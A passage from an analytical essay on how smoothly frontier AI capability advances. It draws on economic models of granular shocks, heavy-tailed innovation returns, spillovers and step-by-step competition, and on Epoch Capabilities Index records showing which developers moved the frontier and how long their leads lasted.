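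They explained 35% of its variation when Gabaix subtracted the overall average and 48% when he subtracted industry averages, after adjusting for the number of variables. With only one earlier year included, the figures were 24% and 33%. He summarizes the share as about one third.

The subtraction in step 2 is meant to remove shocks that all firms share. Gabaix gives the example of an economy in which one firm produces half of output and a million tiny firms produce the rest. One year GDP grows by 3%, with the large firm growing by 6% and the average small firm hardly growing at all. If a shared shock had raised every firm's growth by 3%, the small firms' own shocks must have averaged about −3%. That is close to impossible if those shocks are independent, so the growth must have come from the large firm.

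In 1970, a ten-week strike at General Motors cut the company's sales by 31%. Its sales had been 2.5% of GDP the year before, and Gabaix estimates that the strike directly reduced GDP by about half a percentage point, or about 1.5 points with indirect effects. Growth that year was 3 points below average. General Motors' sales recovered by 36% in 1971. Gabaix notes that the effects of such events tend to reverse, unlike the success of a new car model. For an AI developer, a delayed release probably resembles the strike, since the finished model can still come out later.

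### Objections to the granular account

The subtraction fails if large firms respond more strongly than others to a shared shock. The granular residual was low in 1974 because the rise in oil prices hit the big carmakers especially hard, and Gabaix says 1974 was probably not a granular year. He calls his results provisional for this reason.

In *Instabilities in large economies*, Bonart, Bouchaud and colleagues (2014) point out that the total of many parts can stay volatile when the parts are very unequal in size or strongly correlated. They cite an empirical study that found strong correlation between even very finely divided sectors of the economy, and they say this appears to rule out Gabaix's explanation.

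Among the 100 largest firms, however, Gabaix found correlations of only 0.02 to 0.07. Even correlations this low add up across thousands of pairs of firms. For 100 equal firms with shocks of 12%, a correlation of 0.023 raises the volatility of the total from 1.2% to 2.2%.

Correlation also does not show where a shock began. A firm's trouble spreads to its suppliers and customers, so their growth rates move together even if the original shock hit only one firm. Gabaix describes a model in which every shock hits a single firm, yet firms moving together would appear to account for more than 90% of the variation in output. In Bonart and colleagues' model, the economy becomes unstable if firms adjust production too quickly. As it approaches that point, firms' outputs become almost perfectly correlated, even though their individual shocks are independent. The smoothness of the total depends only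 on the size of the correlation, though the cause matters to anyone who wants to reduce that correlation.

Moran and colleagues tested the same idea within firms, treating each firm as a collection of unequal business units. Such models can explain why large firms are more volatile than simple averaging predicts. But they also predict far more extremely volatile firms than the data contain, because some firms' sales should happen to depend on very few units. The models also predict that a large firm's growth rates, adjusted for that firm's volatility, will follow a bell curve, but extreme years are too common for this at every firm size. Moran and colleagues conclude that nobody yet understands well what drives firms' growth.

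Their results count against this explanation of why large firms are volatile. They do not test Gabaix's claim that shocks to large firms move GDP, which uses the volatility he measured. For AI, they suggest that one would have to measure a developer's $\sigma$ rather than work it out by counting its projects.

More recently, Mandel and Veetil (2026) object in *Shock Propagation and Macroeconomic Fluctuations* that Gabaix and his successors let the economy adjust fully to each shock before the next one arrives. In reality, a shock moves slowly from firm to firm, and new shocks partly cancel it on the way. Suppose each quarter's shock takes effect in four equal parts over a year. Growth in any quarter is then an average over four shocks, and its standard deviation is half as large. In simulations on a reconstructed network of US firms, Mandel and Veetil found that volatility was about a tenth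 of its level under full adjustment, so shocks to single firms explained very little of the fluctuations in output.

Earlier papers, including Bonart and colleagues', found that slow propagation amplifies shocks. Mandel and Veetil attribute the difference partly to unsold goods, which accumulate in the earlier models but not in theirs. The earlier papers also measured how much the level of output varies, while Mandel and Veetil measure how much its growth rate varies. When adjustment is slow, old shocks accumulate in the level of output even as growth from one period to the next becomes steadier.

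Other evidence favours Gabaix's hypothesis. di Giovanni and Levchenko (2012) show that shocks to large firms can help explain why small countries and countries more open to trade have more volatile economies. In *Mandelbrot, Financial Markets and the Origins of "Econophysics"*, Bouchaud (2026), who co-wrote two of the critical papers, still calls the hypothesis a clean and falsifiable mechanism. He adds that financial and network effects also matter.

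Much of this dispute is about whether millions of firms can behave like a few dozen. Frontier AI has a high Herfindahl index because it has so few developers, whether or not their sizes follow Zipf's law. The smoothing that Mandel and Veetil describe does little to smooth the frontier itself, which rises by the full amount on the day a model is released. It matters more for AI's effect on the economy, since businesses take time to adopt a new model.

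### When a few advances outweigh the rest

Even a single developer with no company-wide shocks could progress unevenly if its advances differ enough in size. The usual model for very unequal sizes is a *Pareto distribution*, in which the chance that an advance is larger than $x$ is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$. Advances above a given size are eight times as common as advances above twice that size when the exponent $\alpha$ is 3, but only twice as common when $\alpha$ is 1. A lower exponent means a heavier tail, in which a few advances make up more of the total.

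Above an exponent of 2, the variance is finite and the scatter formula holds, with

$$1 + c^2 = \frac{(\alpha-1)^2}{\alpha(\alpha-2)}$$

A hundred expected jumps give a scatter of 12% at an exponent of 3, and 24% at an exponent of 2.1.

When the exponent $\alpha$ is between 1 and 2, jumps have a finite average size but infinite variance, so the formula no longer works. The average of many jumps still settles, but more slowly. Lévy's theorem, which replaces the usual central limit theorem for such distributions, implies that the typical relative scatter shrinks in proportion to $n^{-(1-1/\alpha)}$. Halving the scatter takes eight times as many jumps at an exponent of 1.5 and 64 times as many at 1.2.

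When the exponent is below 1, even the average jump size is infinite, and averaging fails completely. As more jumps arrive, new record jumps keep appearing that are comparable in size to all the earlier ones combined. At an exponent of 0.5, the total is on average only about twice the largest single jump, whether there have been a thousand jumps or a million.

Real advances have some maximum size, so their average and variance are finite, but that may not help much in practice. If the exponent is 0.5 and the largest possible jump is 10,000 times the smallest, $1+c^2$ is about 34. Reaching a scatter of 10% then takes about 3,400 advances, compared with 100 if they were all the same size.

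### Returns to innovation

Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, examined financial returns in eight datasets of inventions and innovations from companies and universities. In each dataset, the top 10% of cases earned between 48% and 93% of total returns. They conclude that diversifying across even a large portfolio of projects leaves considerable risk. They advise governments to support many projects and to judge a programme by its few big successes rather than its number of failures.

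Their companion paper, *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation* (Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies, 2000), estimated Pareto exponents for the most valuable cases in each set. Nearly all were below 1, where averaging fails. New drugs were the exception, perhaps because several patents often protect one drug. The method of estimating drug profits may also have understated how unequal those profits were.

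Over the full range of values, however, a *log-normal* distribution usually fitted better, meaning that the logarithms of returns follow a bell curve. Its variance is finite, so averaging works eventually. The last column of the table applies the scatter formula to log-normal distributions with the same top-10% shares:

| Data | Cases | Share of value in the top 10% | Pareto exponent of the most valuable cases | Innovations needed for 10% scatter, if log-normal |
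|---|---|---|---|---|
| German patents | 772 | 88% | 0.87 | 42,000 |
| Harvard patent licences | 118 | 84% | 0.71 | 18,000 |
| Venture-backed start-ups | 383 | 62% | 0.97 | 1,200 |
| New drugs, 1970s | 98 | 55% | 1.22 | 700 |
| New drugs, 1980–84 | 66 | 48% | 1.36 | 500 |

Few organisations could run enough projects to average out returns like those on patents, even if the distribution is log-normal.

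Scherer and colleagues also followed an imaginary investment of $1,000 in each of 110 high-technology companies that went public between 1983 and 1986. By the end of 1995 the portfolio was worth $534,580, slightly more than the same money in the NASDAQ index. Three companies, Adobe, Concord Computing and Amgen, made up 39% of that value, and without them the portfolio would have done far worse than the index. The initial search had missed Microsoft, and a $1,000 investment in it would have added almost a quarter to the final value.

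Profits may exaggerate how unequal the underlying technical advances are. In the same data, the tail exponent for the top quarter of surviving companies fell from 1.25 in 1987 to 0.72 in 1995, which means much of the inequality developed after the companies had gone public, usually with a working product. A small technical lead can also win a large market. But differences in the chance of success alone do not seem to produce such unequal returns. When Scherer and colleagues simulated firms with the same potential profit but different chances of technical, commercial and financial success, the top 10% earned only 24% of the total.

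Measuring growth in logarithms, as in the quality-ladder models, makes the jumps even more equal. A method that makes training 100 times as efficient saves far more money than one that doubles efficiency, but its jump on a logarithmic scale is less than seven times as large. Advances in AI could therefore be much more equal in capability than in profit, and averaging could need far fewer of them than we would estimate from the patent data.

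## What changes when progress means the best model and not the sum of all work?

On a quality ladder, every innovator starts from the current leader's product, so each success raises the frontier and the gains add up. If developers instead kept every method secret, an advance at one company would help only that company. The frontier would then be the best model at any single company, and most of the work at companies behind the leader would never raise it.

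### A model that joins the two cases

A *spillover* is the part of one developer's advance that others can build on. Suppose each jump raises the developer that makes it by one point and every other developer by $s$ points, where $s$ lies between 0 and 1. If developer $i$ has made $J_i$ jumps and all developers together have made $S$, its capability has risen by

$$J_i + s(S - J_i) = sS + (1-s)J_i$$

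The term $sS$ is the same for everyone, so the leader is whichever developer has made the most jumps. Calling that number $M$, the frontier has risen by

$$F = sS + (1-s)M$$

If three developers have made 5, 3 and 2 one-point jumps, the frontier has risen by 10 points with full spillover ($s = 1$), by 5 with none ($s = 0$) and by 7.5 with half ($s = 0.5$). The rise is a weighted average of the sum and the maximum, with weights $s$ and $1 - s$.

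The table applies this to an invented case, not a published model or an estimate of any real developer's progress. All developers start at the same level, and each one's jumps follow an independent Poisson process averaging four a year. The figures show the frontier's average growth in points over three years, with its scatter in brackets.

| Developers | Full spillover | Half spillover | No spillover |
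|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 (29%) | 12 (29%) | 12 (29%) |
| 3 | 36 (17%) | 25.5 (17%) | 15.0 (19%) |
| 10 | 120 (9%) | 68.8 (9%) | 17.6 (13%) |

Spillovers affect speed far more than smoothness here. Ten developers move the frontier ten times as far as one if they share everything, but only 47% further than one if they share nothing. The scatter falls in both cases, and half spillover gives nearly as much smoothing as full spillover.

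The advantage of having ten secretive developers also shrinks over time relative to total progress. Each developer improves by four points a year on average, so in the long run the frontier does too. Their lead over a single developer grows only with the square root of time, and after 25 years the frontier is about 16% further along than one developer would be. Even a 10% spillover share raises the long-run rate with ten developers from 4 to 7.6 points a year.

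The effect of merging companies depends on which end of the table applies. Suppose one developer took over the staff and computers of all three and still averaged 36 jumps in three years. With full spillover, nothing would change. With no spillover, average growth would rise from 15 points to 36, and the scatter would fall slightly, from 19% to 17%. Concentration could therefore make progress faster and a little smoother when developers share nothing, but this calculation omits company-wide shocks under a single management, which could change the result.

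Two simplifications favour the full-spillover column. The first is that no two developers make the same discovery, although ten companies working on similar problems would surely duplicate some. The second is that developers keep making jumps at the same rate even when rivals get the benefit without doing the work.

### Why the maximum behaves differently from the average

Without spillovers, three developers make 36 jumps in three years on average, and only 15 of those jumps raise the frontier. Ten developers make 120 jumps on average, and 17.6 of them raise the frontier. The average capability across the ten developers includes every jump, so it is smoother than the frontier, with a scatter of 9% instead of 13%, but it rises only 12 points.

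Each additional developer tends to add less to the maximum, because a newcomer raises it only by being luckier than every existing developer. In the example, the second developer adds 1.9 points over three years, the third adds 1.0, and the next seven add 2.6 in total.

Runners-up also limit how long the frontier stays flat if the leader stalls. Suppose the leader stalls when it is two points ahead. A single rival averaging four jumps a year needs three jumps to pass it, so the frontier stays flat for about nine months. With two such rivals, one of them passes the leader in about six months. If the leader is ten points ahead, a single rival needs almost three years. With full spillover and three developers, there is no flat stretch, and growth drops from 12 points a year to 8 as soon as one developer stops.

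A close rival limits the damage from a leader's bad year, but nothing limits the gain from a good year. More variation can therefore raise the average growth of the best model but not of the sum. Suppose the three developers made a quarter as many jumps, each four times as large. With full spillover, average growth would stay at 36 points and the scatter would double to 33%. With no spillover, average growth would rise from 15.0 points to 17.9 and the scatter from 19% to 34%. When developers keep their work secret, risky research with rare large successes can therefore make the frontier advance faster but less smoothly.

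A leader may also stall on purpose. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that each build their own capability, with no spillovers or random jumps, and defines the frontier as the higher of the two. Each firm can change its speed at any time. Once the frontier passes a safety threshold, which advances steadily, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low, racing at full speed is an equilibrium. If it is high enough, there is an equilibrium in which a leader races to a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until either the threshold or its rival catches up, while the follower keeps racing. During the pause, the frontier is flat even though no research has failed.

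### Laggards that must catch up first

In the invented example, developers make jumps at a fixed rate. Real companies decide how hard to try, and their reasons depend on how far ahead or behind they are. Aghion, Harris and colleagues (2000), in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*, whose final version appeared in 2001, study this with two firms in each industry:

- A firm that is level with its rival, or ahead of it, moves up one step at a rate $x$, which depends on how much it spends on research.
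- A firm that is behind draws level at a rate of $x + h$, where $h$ measures how easily it can imitate the leader.
- One success closes the whole gap, however wide, but the follower needs another one to take the lead.

Let $q_k$ be the share of industries in which one firm is $k$ steps ahead, $x_k$ the leader's rate of innovation there, and $x_0$ the rate of each firm in a level industry. With steps of size $\gamma$, the economy grows at

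$$g = \left(2q_0x_0 + \sum_{k \geq 1} q_k x_k\right)\log\gamma$$

The follower's research does not appear in this equation because, as with separate ladders, only advances at the top count. Catching up matters because it makes the industry level again. Level industries have a factor of 2 because either firm can advance the frontier. If every firm tried equally hard, technology would advance twice as fast in a level industry as in any other.

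Firms usually try hardest when they are level. If two level firms sell identical products, they undercut each other until neither makes a profit. As in Grossman and Helpman's model, a leader gains less from each further step. In a version that Aghion and colleagues roughly matched to the post-war US economy, with steps of 13.5%, the first step ahead brings a profit of 11.9% of the industry's revenue, and the eleventh adds 3.4 percentage points.

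If the products are identical, a follower that draws level earns no immediate profit, only the chance to take the lead later. Fierce competition therefore drives level firms to innovate and can discourage the ones behind. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) isolates these two effects by limiting the gap to one step. If a leader takes a second step, its rival automatically learns to copy the previous technology, so the leader gains nothing from research and does none. Innovation rises at first as weak competition intensifies, because firms in most industries are level and want to escape their rivals. It can fall when competition is already strong, because more industries then have a leader and a discouraged follower.

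They found this inverted-U pattern in data on 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how low profit margins were. The pattern remained when they used privatisations, the European single market and competition rulings to isolate changes in competition that innovation had not caused. They got the same shape when they measured innovation by research spending instead of patents, but the sample was smaller and the estimates were not statistically significant. The model also predicts that more competitive industries have wider technology gaps between firms, and these data support that prediction.

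For frontier AI, the model suggests that progress should be fastest when several developers are close together. Its prediction about a complacent leader applies less well to AI. The model assumes that spending on each industry is fixed, so a leader soon runs out of customers to win. But a much better AI model can attract spending from elsewhere in the economy, which gives a leader more reason to keep improving. Aghion and colleagues note a similar effect for level firms when they relax this assumption.

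Each industry has only two firms, but the economy grows steadily because both papers average over a continuum of industries, as Grossman and Helpman did over products. While the follower in one industry is catching up, the firms in another are level and competing intensely. Frontier AI is closer to a single industry, so the growth equation gives only its average growth rate over a long period that includes fast and slow phases.

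In the one-step version, a single industry advances somewhat more smoothly than it would by pure chance. The frontier can advance only when the firms are level, so the follower has to catch up after each advance before the next one can happen. Each jump therefore requires two random waits, and the sum of two waits varies less, relative to its average, than a single wait. If the two waits are equally long on average and the frontier makes about 12 jumps in three years, the scatter is around 20%, compared with 29% for Poisson arrivals. This regularity depends on a leader that never innovates, which is a poor description of OpenAI or Anthropic.

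The step-by-step model also drops the earlier assumption that sharing has no downside. Aghion and colleagues find that a little imitation almost always raises growth, because it brings industries back to level competition more often. But as imitation becomes arbitrarily easy, growth falls to zero, because a lead disappears before it can recoup the cost of the research behind it. Companies that did research only to profit from a lead would therefore not reach the 120 points in the full-spillover column.

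In one extension, a leader can shelve an innovation so that its rival cannot learn from the finished product. This can be profitable, but never when the newest innovation puts the leader only one step ahead. When the leader shelves an innovation, the best public technology would be worse than the best in existence, and it could later improve by more than any single discovery had added.

### Progress as the best of many draws

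*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) models research as random draws of new production techniques from a probability distribution. The frontier consists of the best technique found so far for each good. Unlike in a ladder model, a new draw does not start from the current best, so most draws bring no improvement, and the search gets harder as the best technique improves. The working-paper version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994), counts an idea as patentable only if it beats every earlier idea for the same good.

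How often a new record appears depends only on the number of draws. Among $K$ independent draws from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the latest one is a record is $1/K$. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) builds a theory of growth on this result. On average, the first hundred draws produce about 5.2 records, the next 900 produce 2.3, and the next 9,000 produce another 2.3. Records therefore become rarer over time if research effort is constant, but if the total number of draws grows exponentially, records keep arriving at a steady average rate of about 0.7 per doubling.

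The size of a record depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly very good draws become scarce:

| Tail | Size of a typical record | Needed for constant percentage growth |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy (Pareto) | The same percentage, however high the frontier | A steady flow of records |
| Thin (exponential) | The same absolute amount, so a shrinking percentage | An exponentially rising flow of records |
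| Bounded (uniform) | Ever smaller, as the frontier nears a ceiling | Impossible in the long run |

If draws come from a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 3, a new record is on average 50% better than the old one, although half of all records are at most 26% better. If they come from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the best of 100 draws averages 5.2 and the best of 10,000 averages 9.8. The next record adds 1 on average in both cases, a gain of about 19% after 100 draws and 10% after 10,000.

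Kortum concluded that constant growth in his model requires a Pareto tail. Jones shows that thin tails can also produce it if the number of draws rises fast enough, which happens when ideas are combinations of earlier ideas. If a recipe can include or leave out each of 20 ingredients, there are about a million possible recipes, and each further ingredient doubles the number. With an exponential tail, the best recipe's quality is roughly proportional to the number of ingredients. Going from 10 ingredients to 20 therefore doubles the best quality, through about 7 records (recipes better than all earlier ones), while going from 100 to 200 doubles it through about 69. The later doubling has ten times as many steps, each about a tenth as large relative to current quality, so growth gets smoother as ingredients are added.

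Best-of-many growth has another property that matters for smoothness. For a Pareto tail with exponent $\beta$, Jones's result means that the frontier $Z$ after $K$ draws satisfies, once $K$ is large,

$$\log Z = \frac{\log K - \log \varepsilon}{\beta}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random but has the same distribution at every date. The frontier's typical distance from its trend therefore never widens, as it does on a quality ladder. An unusually large record makes the next ones rarer, until the growing number of draws has caught up with it.

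Growth varies much less than it would if records arrived independently of one another. In a period with 12 expected records, the standard deviation of log growth is about 15% of its average, compared with 41% for independent records of the same sizes. With four times as many expected records, the 15% falls to about 4%, whereas the usual square-root rule would only halve it.

Patent data were the original evidence on the shape of the tail. American inventors received roughly 40,000 US patents in each of the years 1915, 1950 and 1985, while growth was fairly steady, which is consistent with the large proportional steps in Kortum's model. Jones adds that the US patent office granted 390,000 patents in 2019, 186,000 of them of US origin. He calculates that in Kortum's model this rise would imply an eightfold increase in economic growth, and nothing close to that has happened. He takes this as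 evidence for thin tails and many small ideas. Changes in patent law weaken the inference. A measure of breakthrough patents, which should be less sensitive to those changes, was fairly flat from 1950 to 1980 and then rose sharply.

It is unclear whether AI progress resembles a series of draws. A developer that tries hundreds of data mixtures or network designs and keeps the best is making draws, but its next round of experiments normally starts from the winner. Kortum left such spillovers out for simplicity and suggested adding them by letting each success improve the distribution from which later researchers draw. Jones prefers to keep the distribution fixed. He accounts for the order of discoveries by treating old ideas as ingredients of new ones, since nobody could have invented the smartphone before the telephone and the semiconductor. His calculations also treat draws as independent,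 but two training recipes that share most of their ingredients will tend to succeed or fail together. If one breakthrough improves everything that developers try afterwards, no later slowdown brings the frontier back to its old trend.

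## How smooth has the frontier been, and who moved it?

Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by about 14 points a year. Epoch AI fitted this trend to the 13 reasoning models that had the highest score of any model on release, using data from 1 September 2026. A separate line through the 10 record-setters among models without reasoning, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rises by only 6 points a year.

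The last column below gives each reasoning model's distance from the 14-point line.

| Model | Developer | Release | ECI | Step | Distance from line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.64 | | −0.7 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.67 | 6.03 | +1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.63 | 1.96 | −0.4 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.06 | 2.43 | +1.4 |
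| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.51 | 0.45 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.00 | 2.49 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.29 | 0.29 | −2.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.06 | 2.77 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.07 | 2.01 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.22 | 1.15 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.55 | 2.33 | +0.3 |
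| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.71 | 3.16 | +1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.48 | 0.77 | +0.5 |

On release days, when the frontier has just jumped, its typical (root-mean-square) distance from the trend line is about 1 point, or one month of growth. Between releases it falls further behind, and the day before o1 came out it was more than 4 points below the line.

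The frontier looks much smoother over longer windows, as did the invented series at the start. In the seven quarters from 12 September 2024, it gained 0, 6.0, 4.8, 2.5, 5.1, 3.5 and 3.9 points.

| Window | Trend growth | Actual growth, lowest to highest | Average gap | Gap as share of trend growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter (seven) | 3.7 | 0 to 6.0 | 1.5 | 40% |
| Half-year (three) | 7.3 | 6.0 to 8.6 | 0.8 | 12% |

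### What random arrivals would have given

If the 12 steps had instead been independent Poisson arrivals with the same average rate, 6.9 a year, and the same mix of sizes, the average step of 2.15 points would give an average gain of about 15 points a year. The average squared step is 6.8, so the variance of a year's growth would be $6.9 \times 6.8 \approx 47$, a standard deviation of about 7 points.

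The records would lie closer than that to a fitted line, because a line fitted afterwards captures some of the luck. For a random walk, the average squared distance from the best-fitting line is about one fifteenth of the variance of growth over the whole period. That variance is $12 \times 6.8 \approx 82$, so the typical distance is about 2.3 points. The real records lie less than half that far from their line.

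One reason is that they arrived at fairly regular intervals. The average wait was 53 days, with a standard deviation of 25. With Poisson arrivals, a sample of 12 waits would usually have a standard deviation nearer 50 days.

Fast and slow stretches also tended to cancel out. The steps to o1, o3 and GPT-5 were larger than the trend predicts for the time since the previous record, and the step after each was smaller. Steps switched between larger and smaller than predicted in 9 of 11 cases, while independent steps would switch about half the time. Measurement error can produce the same alternation, since a score that is too high makes the step to it too large and the next step too small. But error would scatter the records more widely around the trend line, so it can't explain why they lie so close to it.

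There is no sign that longer waits between records brought larger steps, as they would if research advanced steadily and only the releases were uneven. The correlation between wait length and step size is 0.28, and it drops to −0.25 without o1. A single developer's steady progress could still be hard to see here, because the next record often comes from another company.

### Why the record is only suggestive

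This period contains only one full year of growth and part of another, which is too little to estimate how much annual growth varies. Epoch AI also chose where to start the line after seeing that reasoning models had changed the trend.

The straight line accounts for about 98% of the variation in the records, but it would still account for around 90% with the random steps above. A frontier never falls, so even random steps fit a rising line well, which makes the 98% weaker evidence of smooth progress than it sounds.

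The scores are also uncertain. For 10 of the 12 models that raised the frontier, the 90% interval around the score is wider than the model's gain over the previous best score. The exceptions are o1, which gained 6 points and has a 2.8-point interval, and GPT-5, which has no interval because Epoch AI fixes its score at 150. The intervals overstate the uncertainty about which model was ahead, because the scores of two models tested on the same benchmarks share some of the same errors.

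But small leads can reverse when Epoch AI updates the index. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, giving Anthropic its first lead since Claude 3.5 Sonnet two years earlier. Epoch AI's analysis that summer of how long models stay in first place showed GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points. By September, Fable 5 was ahead again, by 0.8 points.

Epoch AI has since adopted a method that can compare models directly, introduced in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026). *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a 99% probability that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, is more capable than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72% probability that it is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

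### Two larger steps

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have since raised the record by more than most earlier models did. Lee gives Astra a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Fable 5.1, released two days before Astra, scored 164, so it probably held the record for those two days.

By November, Astra's score was 169. Bogaart and colleagues report that Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174. Epoch AI's line predicts about 168 for that date, which puts Fable 5.2 6 points, or about five months, ahead. The score is also at the upper edge of the 90% prediction band of 164.5 to 174.

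Part of this gap could come from changes in the index. The new method moved scores by only about 1 point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, but Astra's score differs by 3 points between the two Epoch AI publications. That difference is larger than 10 of the 12 steps in the table. Bogaart and colleagues mention the recent debate about whether AI is now speeding up AI research, and add that Fable's score is "just one data point".

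### Who moved the frontier

OpenAI accounted for 20.3 of the 25.8 points the frontier gained between o1-mini and Fable 5 (79 percent), Google DeepMind for 4.7 (18 percent) and Anthropic for 0.8 (3 percent). The Herfindahl index of these shares is 0.65, which corresponds to about 1.5 equal-sized developers.

A longer period gives nearly the same result. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Fable 5, OpenAI's share was 81%, and the effective number was again 1.5. If we add the two latest records, ignoring the change of method and Fable 5.1, OpenAI's share falls to about 72% and the effective number rises to 1.8.

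The choice of which versions to count matters more. Five of OpenAI's records came from Pro versions of its models, which use more computing power on each answer. Leaving those out reduces OpenAI's share to 66%, raises Anthropic's to 15%, and gives an effective number of 2.0. Anthropic's share rises mainly because Fable 5 then follows the ordinary GPT-5.5, which scored 158.67, so Fable 5's step grows from 0.8 to 3.8 points.

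Averaging across companies cannot explain much of the smoothness, because there were fewer than two effective developers on almost any count. OpenAI's records alone lie about as close to the line as the full set does, typically 1.1 points away. Without the Google DeepMind and Anthropic models, the frontier would have reached Gemini 2.5 Pro's level 16 days later, with o3, and Gemini 3 Pro's level 23 days later, with GPT-5.2 Pro. Whatever made progress steady in this period therefore mostly operated inside one company or affected all of them.

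### The frontier without OpenAI

Shares of past steps do not tell us how much the frontier depended on OpenAI, because a rival may have been only weeks behind. The same data can show this. If we remove every OpenAI model and rebuild the frontier from the rest, other developers reach OpenAI's ten records after these delays:

| OpenAI record | ECI | First other model at that level | Delay in months |
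|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 136.64 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 |
| o1 | 142.67 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.4 |
| o3 | 147.06 | Gemini 3 Pro | 7.1 |
| o3-pro | 147.51 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.3 |
| GPT-5 | 150.00 | Gemini 3 Pro | 3.4 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 150.29 | Gemini 3 Pro | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.07 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.22 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.55 | Claude Fable 5 | 3.2 |
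| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.71 | Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 |

The median delay is three and a half months. The longest delay depends on a tiny difference in scores. xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.15 points of o3 after less than three months, and that gap is well inside the uncertainty of either score.

The rebuilt frontier is rougher than the real one. After Grok 4 in July 2025, it rises by only 0.02 points until November, when Gemini 3 Pro adds 6.1 points. DeepSeek-R1 and Fable 5 each add more than 4.5 points, while in the real series only o1 added that much. The rebuilt records typically lie 1.7 points from their own trend line, compared with about 1 point for the real ones.

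Without OpenAI's models, the frontier would still have risen by about 15 points a year, no slower than the real frontier. The two reach the same level in June 2026, because Fable 5 is the best model in both. OpenAI made 79% of the gains since o1-mini, but without its models the best available AI would have been only a few months behind for most of that period.

The calculation assumes that, without OpenAI, every other company would have released the same models on the same dates. Rivals could study OpenAI's products and publications, and o1 showed them that reasoning models worked. Without that example, DeepSeek-R1 and the models after it might have come later or been weaker. But OpenAI's researchers, chips and customers would probably have gone to other companies, which could have sped those companies up. The delays in the table measure how closely rivals followed OpenAI, not what would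 have happened if OpenAI had never existed.

### How long does a lead last?

GPT-4 was the best model for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 more leading models up to June 2026, which held first place for a median of about seven weeks. The second-longest lead was o1's, at 98 days. Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score as a new lead, however small, and notes that several leads would last somewhat longer if it counted only statistically significant differences.

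*GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, from The Decoder, interprets this as fiercer competition between companies, with faster but smaller jumps. ECI scores only partly support the claim about jumps. The steps after o1 averaged 1.8 points, compared with more than 6 each for o1-mini and o1. But the four steps between GPT-4 and o1-mini were even smaller, at 0.3 to 1.2 points each.

The count of 17 also includes cases where a company overtook its own model. Epoch AI's September data contain the same number of new leaders after GPT-4, if Fable 5 is included. First place passed from one developer to another in only nine of those cases, and in the other eight OpenAI replaced its own model.

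Developers hold the lead much longer than individual models do. Between the releases of o1-mini and Fable 5, OpenAI had the best model on 94% of days. It led for 200 days, lost first place to Google DeepMind for 16, led for another 216, lost first place for 23, and led for 180 more. First place has since gone from Anthropic to OpenAI and back within six months, so OpenAI's dominance may have ended.

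The leading company can also depend on the index, so two indices can rise at similar rates while different companies account for the gains. Fable 5.2 took the ECI record from OpenAI's Astra. But on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, another company that tests AI models, the previous leader was Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. A week later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon.

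### One line or two?

The frontier looks smooth after September 2024 partly because Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models starts there. OpenAI's o1-mini, released that month, had an ECI 6.6 points above the 130 of the best earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That was the largest step between GPT-4 and Fable 5, yet o1-mini is slightly below that line.

The jump does not show up as a deviation because the analysis uses separate lines for reasoning models and other models. On 12 September 2024, the reasoning line is 4.7 points above the other, which equals almost nine months of growth at the old rate. A single line through all 18 records from GPT-4 to Fable 5 would rise by 13.6 points a year, but records would typically be 3 points away from it instead of 1. GPT-4 would be 9 points above it, and the four records before o1-mini would each be about 4 points below. Together, o1-mini and o1 account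 for 35% of the frontier's growth between GPT-4 and Fable 5.

There are good reasons to use two lines. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight types of curve on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming. The comparison worked like a series of forecasts:

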